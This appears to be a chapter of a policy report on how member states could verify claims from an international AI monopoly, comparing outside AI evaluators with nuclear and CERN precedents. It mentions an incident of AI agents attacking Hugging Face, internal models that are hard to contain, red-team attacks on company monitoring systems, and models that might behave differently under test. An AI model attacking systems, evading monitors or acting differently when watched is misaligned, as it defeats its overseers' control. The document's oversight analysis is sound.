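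Even the two-thirds rule may not stop the United States from acting alone. Before anyone bought the 23 per cent, or if companies bought all of it, only the other 77 per cent of votes would be in use. The American share of those would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two thirds. MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text leaves that condition out.

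Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, where the government would have legal power over the buildings, the electricity supply and many of the people who worked there. The rest would be in other founding countries, which could at least measure how much power their own sites used. A country in Africa or South America would depend on what the founders chose to pass on. Five of the founders already share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

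The contractor that built the systems, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would also know a great deal about them, because its engineers would write the code, run the tests and remember which experiments had failed. The project's own staff would rely on the contractor's reports, and might have fewer people able to question them than the American government did.

The contractor would probably know most, followed by the host government, the international secretariat, and then everybody else. The project's information advantage over the United States could be quite small, perhaps smaller than the IAEA's on a distant country's enrichment plant, but its advantage over New Zealand could be very large. If Washington and the secretariat disagreed about whether a system was safe, New Zealand could not test either account, whereas governments could test the Niger letters in 2003.

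MacAskill includes two safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The model weights would, if technically feasible, be encrypted and split between the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would give smaller founders real power, but their leaders would still need to know when to use a kill switch, and the evidence for that decision would come mainly from the contractor and the United States.

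### Independent sources compared

The three bodies report on different things, so the table below compares rough equivalents. Capabilities are those of a country's nuclear plants for the IAEA, its economy for the IMF and an AI system for the AI body. Performance is that of the IAEA's inspections, the IMF's forecasts and the AI body's finished systems. The last column assumes a strict monopoly that has lasted about five years.

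| Claim | IAEA: who else has evidence | IMF: who else has evidence | AI body: who else would have evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Specialists in about two dozen governments, exporters of nuclear equipment, buyers of satellite images | Lenders, rating agencies, the World Bank, large finance ministries | Users of released systems; testers of old open-weight models, for a floor only; the contractor and host government, if there are any |
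| Risks | A few intelligence services; laboratories in 13 states that analyse samples | Foreign banks and private forecasters, though forecasters often miss the same crises; almost nobody on the quality of bank loans | Staff willing to speak, victims of an escape, and the contractor and host government; for an unreleased system, nobody whose evidence did not come from the body or its contractor |
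| Performance | Laboratories that compare results, governments that built the instruments, later discoveries such as Iraq's in 1991 | Anyone who compares published forecasts with what happened | Hospitals, companies and drug regulators that use or test the results |

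## What outside testers can establish when the developer controls access

Today's AI companies decide which outsiders may examine their systems, how closely and for how long, much as the AI body would. Outsiders' attempts to check these companies are therefore the closest evidence on how well a member state could check the body. This evidence may be too encouraging, because the companies have competitors and were under heavy public pressure in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It may also be too discouraging, because the companies grant most of this access voluntarily, whereas a treaty could make it a right.

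### Four kinds of access

Public use is the most limited kind of access. Anyone can buy a released system, give it tasks and count its mistakes, which is enough to judge how well it works and to prove that it can do certain things. Outsiders can also track how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combined public test scores into one index and found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Progress may be getting harder to track, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models are quickly improving at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Public use also provides no evidence about unreleased systems, and little about what a released system could do without its safeguards.

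With early access, testers get a finished system shortly before the public does. The non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way in 2026. Early access can support a claim that a system is safe enough to release, in time to affect that decision, but the system may already have done harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety lab, wants to do more of the work it recommends, but the attack illustrates its point well. Early access would also be of little use under MAGIC, which might not release its systems.

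Evaluators with staff-like access can use a company's internal tools and unreleased models, read its records, and often talk to its employees. They can then examine claims about how the company monitors its systems, and compare what it publishes with what it knows. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Small teams can find a lot with this kind of access. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and later another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered several new weaknesses.

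With access to the model weights and training data, testers could retrain a frontier system, as anyone can with an open-weight model, and search the data for answers to a test. They need this access to check some claims, such as that a system would lack an ability even after somebody tried to train it in. This is the most dangerous kind of access because thieves could steal the weights from an evaluator. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. As a compromise, companies could let outsiders work with these materials on their premises, and OpenAI now offers part of this.

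### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check on a frontier developer so far concerns whether AI is speeding up AI research. As Cotra explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Members of the AI body would want to know the same thing about its systems, because if those systems doubled its rate of progress, members would have half as much time to make decisions.

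The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, Anthropic's headcount, figures on how its staff used AI, and forecasts for a future model.

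METR published one main measurement, which uses an internal version of the Epoch index. The index rests on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a common form, the chance that a model passes a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the record of passes and failures, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests connect the internal scores to the public ones, so outsiders cannot compare the two directly.

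METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, which may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. METR settled on "about twice", and said that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Progress was already fast during the comparison period, since Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024.

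METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Readers cannot assess this figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report, so she could not check the reasons either.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader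 cannot tell whether another team would have reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic's reason for withholding details, that they could accelerate competitors, would carry less weight under a monopoly, which would have no legal competitors. The AI body would probably argue instead that the details could help someone build a system in secret.

### What the August report left out

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated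 from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the company's doubt about which side of its own threshold it was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. How much METR influenced this is unclear, since Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

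A government with only the August report could not have known that "less than double" might mean 1.97. This is probably the best argument for giving outside testers staff-like access. The work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year for one person, and nearly any member state could fund that if it could find someone with the skills. The delay is a bigger problem. METR's correction came two to three months after the original report. If progress is twice as fast as before, that delay equals four to six months at the earlier rate. A vote on the next training run might happen before such a correction arrives.

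### Who may redact, delay or refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR in October, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the redaction terms. They are narrower than those for METR's November assessment, although one permitted category of redaction, model architecture, could still cover a lot.

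OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the OpenAI terms.

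| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, offices and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must tell OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | None described |
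| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and legal advice | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
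| Evaluator's right of reply | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. As part of the programme, METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

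Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that the access it received was "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

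Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is the most relevant one for a member state. The public will learn about systems it can already use, but only the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings on internal-only models. If the AI body adopted the same rule, member states without a seat on its board would not receive those findings in full.

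Before any of these terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not hold Anthropic to account, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties do not seem to have kept METR quiet, since it publicly criticised two Anthropic risk reports in 2026. METR took no payment for the November assessment, and it reported $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August.

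Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to do its work does depend on it. If Anthropic refuses access, an evaluator such as METR can still work with OpenAI or Google. An evaluator of an international AI monopoly would have no other developer to work with, and might word its findings more cautiously to keep its access.

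### What release makes possible

Outsiders need much less from a developer once it has released a system. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

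A small organisation found a 17-point difference that standard tests had missed, because it knew what good work in its field looked like. A tax office or a hospital could test models the same way on its own files. Different offices might rank the models differently, but each would care more about which model did its own work best.

Releasing a model can also help outsiders assess its risks. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. For example, the staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because the model had since been on sale, METR had found in its own tests that the model was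 incapable of such work in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. Had Anthropic kept the model in-house, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on its report.

Companies keep some models in-house, and these seem to be the most worrying. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

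Outsiders cannot repeat Epoch AI's exercise on these unreleased models, so the public has only employees' opinions, relayed by a journalist. Unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Under MAGIC, all the body's systems could be closed to outside testing in the same way.

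### Claims that check themselves

Outside testers can check some claims without any access. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space has some region, smaller than the whole space but larger than a single point, that it never moves anything out of. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a region.

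*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers, programs that test every step against the rules of logic. Any university can run such a program. The university's mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that takes far less work than checking the proof, and they would not have to trust Anthropic.

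The proof is also evidence about a system outsiders cannot use. An internal model found the argument, so Anthropic has at least one unreleased model that can do mathematics of this standard. But outsiders cannot use the proof to confirm Anthropic's account of how it was found, including how many attempts failed first or how much people helped. Similarly, no number of correct proofs from the AI body would give members a reason to believe its safety reports, though members might well start to believe them anyway.

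A claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability is only as reliable as the search behind it. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system could help a novice make a virus. If testers would find the ability half the time when it exists, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. If they would find it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If they would find it only one time in ten, it falls only to about 18 per cent. The testers' report might be worded identically in all three cases.

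The AI body would know how many people had searched, for how long and with what tools, while a member would know only what the body disclosed. Developers can also overestimate how thorough their own searches were. Within three weeks, small METR teams found weaknesses in two companies' monitoring that the companies had missed. Even a thorough search is informative only if the system behaves the same way whether or not people are testing it.

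Many of the claims that matter most to members are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than the absence of an ability. METR could recalculate Anthropic's speed-up because it had the data, but it still had to judge which tests to include and where the trend had changed, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Another team with the same data could at least have seen which of those choices affected the result.

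### Using the AI body's own systems to check it

A member country without specialists could ask the AI body's own system to review the body's reports. The system might read them more carefully than any official, and a small country would have the same help as a large one. In a similar arrangement, Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI during an assessment, and METR used it mostly for data analysis.

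An AI system could give members expertise but not evidence. It could check a report's arithmetic, explain its methods and suggest which missing test to ask about. It could not describe an experiment that the staff had left out of the report unless they gave it the files.

When the system finds an error that an official can confirm, it doesn't matter who built the system. If it had noticed the missing survey answer in Anthropic's February report, anyone with the survey could have looked up the answer. So even a biased checker can add evidence by finding faults. But if it finds none, the member again has to judge how thorough the search was, and this time the organisation under review built the system that did the searching.

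The system's opinion on matters of judgement, such as whether the evidence justifies a larger training run, is not independent if the AI body trained it and can change it. It may have learned the staff's assumptions, and the staff may have used it to write the report. Epoch AI found that the models it tested preferred their own output to better human work, so a system would probably grade its own safety report generously.

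Under the earlier formula, the organisation had an information advantage of 91 per cent over a member with poor sources of its own (s = 1). If the organisation's AI reviews the report, agrees with it and shares all its errors, the advantage is still 91 per cent. A member that mistook the review for independent evidence as good as the report itself would think its remaining uncertainty had fallen from 0.045 to 0.024, when it was still 0.045.

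A weaker system with different errors would be more useful. Suppose the member used an old commercial model, saved from before the ban, whose review was only a quarter as precise as the report but fully independent of it. The member's own sources would rise from s = 1 to s = 6, and the body's advantage would fall from 91 to 74 per cent. Today a government could get a stronger check of this kind by having one company's model review another company's report. Real models would do worse than in this calculation, because developers train them on much the same text and their errors probably overlap. An old model might also fail to follow a much newer one's work, except where the newer one had to write out every step, as in a proof.

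## Earlier bodies that held the only instrument and judged its risks

An international AI monopoly would report on its own machines and have no rivals. Its closest precedents are the Atomic Development Authority, which diplomats discussed in 1946 but never created; the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975; and CERN, the European laboratory that runs the world's largest particle collider.

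### The authority that governments never created

In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group. Its only physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee.

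The group unanimously rejected the simpler idea it had started from, letting countries run their own nuclear plants and sending in inspectors. Peaceful and military work shared most of their steps, and by one estimate a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The group also doubted that able scientists would want the dreary job of inspector.

The most original argument in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report was that the agency controlling atomic energy had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. An inspector can only look for methods he has heard of, and a government that found a new way to make bomb material would hide it. The agency therefore had to do leading research itself, even on atomic explosives. This research would also alert it when an activity that everyone had thought safe became dangerous, and would help it recruit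 scientists whom a police force could not attract.

The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies and every plant that made material for bombs. A plant in anyone else's hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would have to find it but not prove what its owner intended. The plans for an AI monopoly treat large training runs similarly. The argument for doing research also applies to AI. If better algorithms let outsiders do more with less computing power, a body that had stopped frontier research would not know where to set the legal limit.

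The same research would put the Authority far ahead of its members in knowledge. Barnard and colleagues saw this and wrote that nations had to be "thoroughly informed at all times" about its operations. They suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also expected a multinational staff and regular dealings over licences to keep governments in touch. They left the details to later negotiators and thought the difficulties manageable.

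They also wanted to leave as much nuclear work as possible in national and private hands. Universities and companies could have done any research except on explosives, and could have run small reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. Member countries would therefore have kept physicists and reactor engineers able to question the Authority, though none with recent experience of bombs.

This division depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with similar atoms to make it hard to use in a weapon. Denaturing later proved much less effective for plutonium than the group had hoped. AI has no good equivalent even in theory, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards away. A cautious AI body would probably let its members keep much less than the 1946 plan did.

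President Truman gave the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented a tougher version to the UN in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and objected to foreigners controlling Soviet industry. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition stopped it from going further, so nobody knows whether the Authority would have kept its members informed.

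The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects plants it does not own, which is close to the arrangement the group had thought hopeless. It failed to notice Iraq's secret programme before 1991, the sort of failure the group had predicted. But its members can check its work because they kept the dangerous activities for themselves. The Authority would probably have been better than the IAEA at catching cheats, but harder for governments to check.

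### The Atomic Energy Commission and its accident study

The United States soon tested the kind of oversight that the group had recommended. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and Lilienthal became its first chairman. The AEC owned all bomb material and the plants that made it, and controlled access to secret nuclear data. In 1954 Congress also made it responsible for promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of eighteen members of Congress, oversaw the AEC. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which gave it a stronger right to information than most international boards have.

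The best account of how this worked is Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). Walker was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, and he had full access to its documents.

WASH-740, a 1957 report by scientists at Brookhaven, one of the AEC's laboratories, estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. The Price-Anderson Act, under which the government insured the industry against accidents, was due for renewal, and the committee needed to know whether the industry still required this insurance. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired the update's steering committee, and ten Brookhaven scientists did the calculations.

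Reactors had grown, so they held more radioactive material. The scientists found that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. AEC staff asked them to take new safety equipment into account. The scientists refused, because nobody had shown that the equipment would work.

The staff then hoped to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely. A contractor examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor per year. Even with no catastrophes, the lowest limit a record of that length could support was about three in 1,500, just as it was three in a million for the hospital tasks.

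A second method, which relied more on judgement, gave a chance between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ a year, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). The two methods differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

Frightening figures would have embarrassed the AEC by helping opponents of nuclear power, and reassuring ones by suggesting that the industry did not need government insurance. Beck showed the drafts to an industry committee, which asked him to keep the results from the public. Commissioner John Palfrey at first wanted to publish the results. He pointed out that the AEC was telling cities the risk was small enough for them to bear while telling Congress it was too large for the manufacturers.

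Palfrey later gave in. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that accidents had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 figures. The letter contained no new numbers. Chet Holifield, one of the committee's leaders, had already approved a draft.

David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a planned reactor in California, asked Palfrey for the study. Palfrey replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". The AEC could hide the results without secrecy laws by saying that it had never finished the study.

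Pesonen, who knew about the update only because Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech, accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it. Anyone with the 1957 report could work out that a larger reactor would have a worse accident, but only the AEC and its contractors knew how much worse. According to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the results came out eight years later, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

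Walker thinks the AEC had good reason to fear that opponents would exploit the figures. He also thinks the update contained little that would have been new to reactor scientists. But he concludes that the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power compromised its work as a regulator.

The Joint Committee had a legal right to the full study, but its leaders were as eager as the AEC for nuclear power to grow, and they accepted the letter. The coal industry had the money and the motive to expose the AEC, but in the spring of 1965 the two sides reached an unwritten understanding that coal companies would stop attacking nuclear power on safety and the AEC would stop attacking coal for polluting the air. The economic models in which a second expert with the opposite bias brings out the truth assume that the experts do not make such bargains.

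### The hearings on emergency cooling

Until 1966 the AEC relied on the thick building around a reactor to hold in radioactive material. Experts then realised that in the new, larger reactors a melted core might break through it. Safety came to depend on the emergency cooling system, which was meant to flood the core with water if a main pipe broke.

In late 1970, contractors for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, found that the metal tubes holding the fuel could become brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers had claimed.

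The AEC kept the Idaho results from the public and, at first, from the Joint Committee. Two committee members heard about them while visiting the test site. The AEC then rushed out interim rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished its work. One rule limited the temperature of the tubes to 2,300 °F (1,260 °C).

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, replied a month later that the cooling systems were "likely to fail". It had no laboratory or new data, but it could reinterpret the AEC's results once they were released. That December a licensing board, one of the panels that ruled on individual plants, announced that it lacked the information to license a reactor at Indian Point, near New York.

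The AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in January 1972. The participants were the AEC's staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, which the Union of Concerned Scientists advised (Ford and Kendall, *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, 1974). AEC employees sat as the hearing board. According to the NRC's short official history, the hearings took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

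The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own network. Oak Ridge staff had already told the AEC privately that the temperature limit might not keep the tubes from becoming brittle. The hearings made such disagreements among the AEC's experts public, and opponents accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position.

The AEC's standing committee of safety advisers, the ACRS, stayed away from the rule-making hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, the committee's chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC that its advice should reach the public only in written reports that represented a consensus. This rule may have encouraged frank discussion in private, but it also kept outsiders from learning how far the advisers disagreed.

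The final rule made small but important changes, including a lower temperature limit of 2,200 °F. The AEC refused a request to close 20 plants or reduce their power, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). The critics had probably overstated the danger, because the Idaho model was a poor copy of a real reactor, and Walker notes that researchers eventually settled the main questions. But the critics were right that the AEC had been licensing plants without the evidence it needed.

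Most of the people who could challenge the AEC had trained at institutions it funded. In 1969 the agency had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors, including universities, had about 125,000. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who claimed that year that the agency's radiation limits could allow 17,000 extra cancers annually, worked at an AEC-funded laboratory. Most radiation specialists thought their estimate was much too high. Other critics came from other fields, such as Henry Kendall, a particle physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped lead the Union of Concerned Scientists' case against the agency.

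Private companies also built the reactors, so thousands of engineers understood them without working for the AEC, and other countries ran reactors too. The AI body would have neither of these checks unless it hired a contractor. Under the secrecy rules proposed for MAGIC, scientists like those at Oak Ridge would each see only one part of the research.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a new energy agency, which took over development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation. Critics had long complained that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to regulate it. The Arab oil embargo was also a major reason for the split. President Nixon wanted a separate regulator partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

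The AEC had already commissioned a replacement for its suppressed 1965 study, and Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led the work. When the new study came out in 1975, reviewers found bad comparisons, incomplete data and calculation errors, and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected it. Wellock nevertheless credits it with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year, and it became the foundation of modern methods for estimating reactor risk. The 1965 study might have been as useful if the AEC had let critics attack it.

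### CERN's safety review

CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at higher energies than any other machine. Before the collider started in September 2008, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN asked five physicists, four of them on its own staff, to examine the risks.

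Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. A cosmic ray strikes a proton that is almost at rest, so it needs far more energy than an LHC proton to produce an equally violent collision. If S is the total energy of the LHC collision and m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, the cosmic ray needs

E = S² / 2m.

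The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was designed to collide protons at 14,000 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton, whose mass is 0.938 GeV, needs an energy of about 10⁸ GeV to produce an equivalent collision. Observatories had counted cosmic rays of that energy for decades. Physicists reviewing the LHC's safety calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them had hit the Earth since it formed without destroying it, which is equivalent to over 100,000 complete LHC research programmes.

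This argument had a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, answered this in a separate paper using white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. A white dwarf would stop even a fast black hole, and the dangerous kinds would then have consumed the star. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so either such black holes do not form or they do no harm.

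Outsiders could check nearly all of this without CERN's help. CERN's exclusive control of the machine hardly mattered, because cosmic rays had long been producing comparable collisions in nature. Other institutions had supplied the cosmic-ray counts and the ages of the stars, and the equations were in textbooks and journals. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council reviewed the work and endorsed it. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published an objection, and within weeks Giddings and Mangano published a reply arguing that his calculation was inconsistent.

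Published physics could not reveal faults in the LHC itself. Nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a large helium leak, and repairs took more than a year. Only people with access to the machine could have found that fault beforehand. Most risks of a frontier AI system would likewise depend on details of what the AI body had built. There is also no natural record of such systems running for billions of years, as there is for high-energy particle collisions.

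A very small estimate of risk can also be less informative than it looks. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the LHC as an example in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. A member of the AI body that read "one in a billion" in a safety report would mainly learn how much the staff trusted their own reasoning. A second argument from different evidence, such as the white dwarfs, would be more useful to that member than a lower estimate from the first argument.

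### What a judge could do

Opponents asked courts to stop the LHC. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one case in 2008 without ruling on the physics. It found that the American contribution to the project was too small for US environmental law to apply.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a court should do if it had to rule on the LHC's risks. Nearly everyone able to follow the calculations was a particle physicist, and the LHC was the centre of the field. Even physicists who did not work for CERN had colleagues, students or future research that depended on it. A judge could not evaluate the arguments alone or find enough disinterested experts to evaluate them.

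Courts had faced a milder form of this problem with the AEC. According to ELR's *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973), Judge David Bazelon let nine reactors with a newly discovered fuel defect keep running, but suggested that the agency hear experts with opposing views and allow some cross-examination. Those procedures work only where there are opposing experts.

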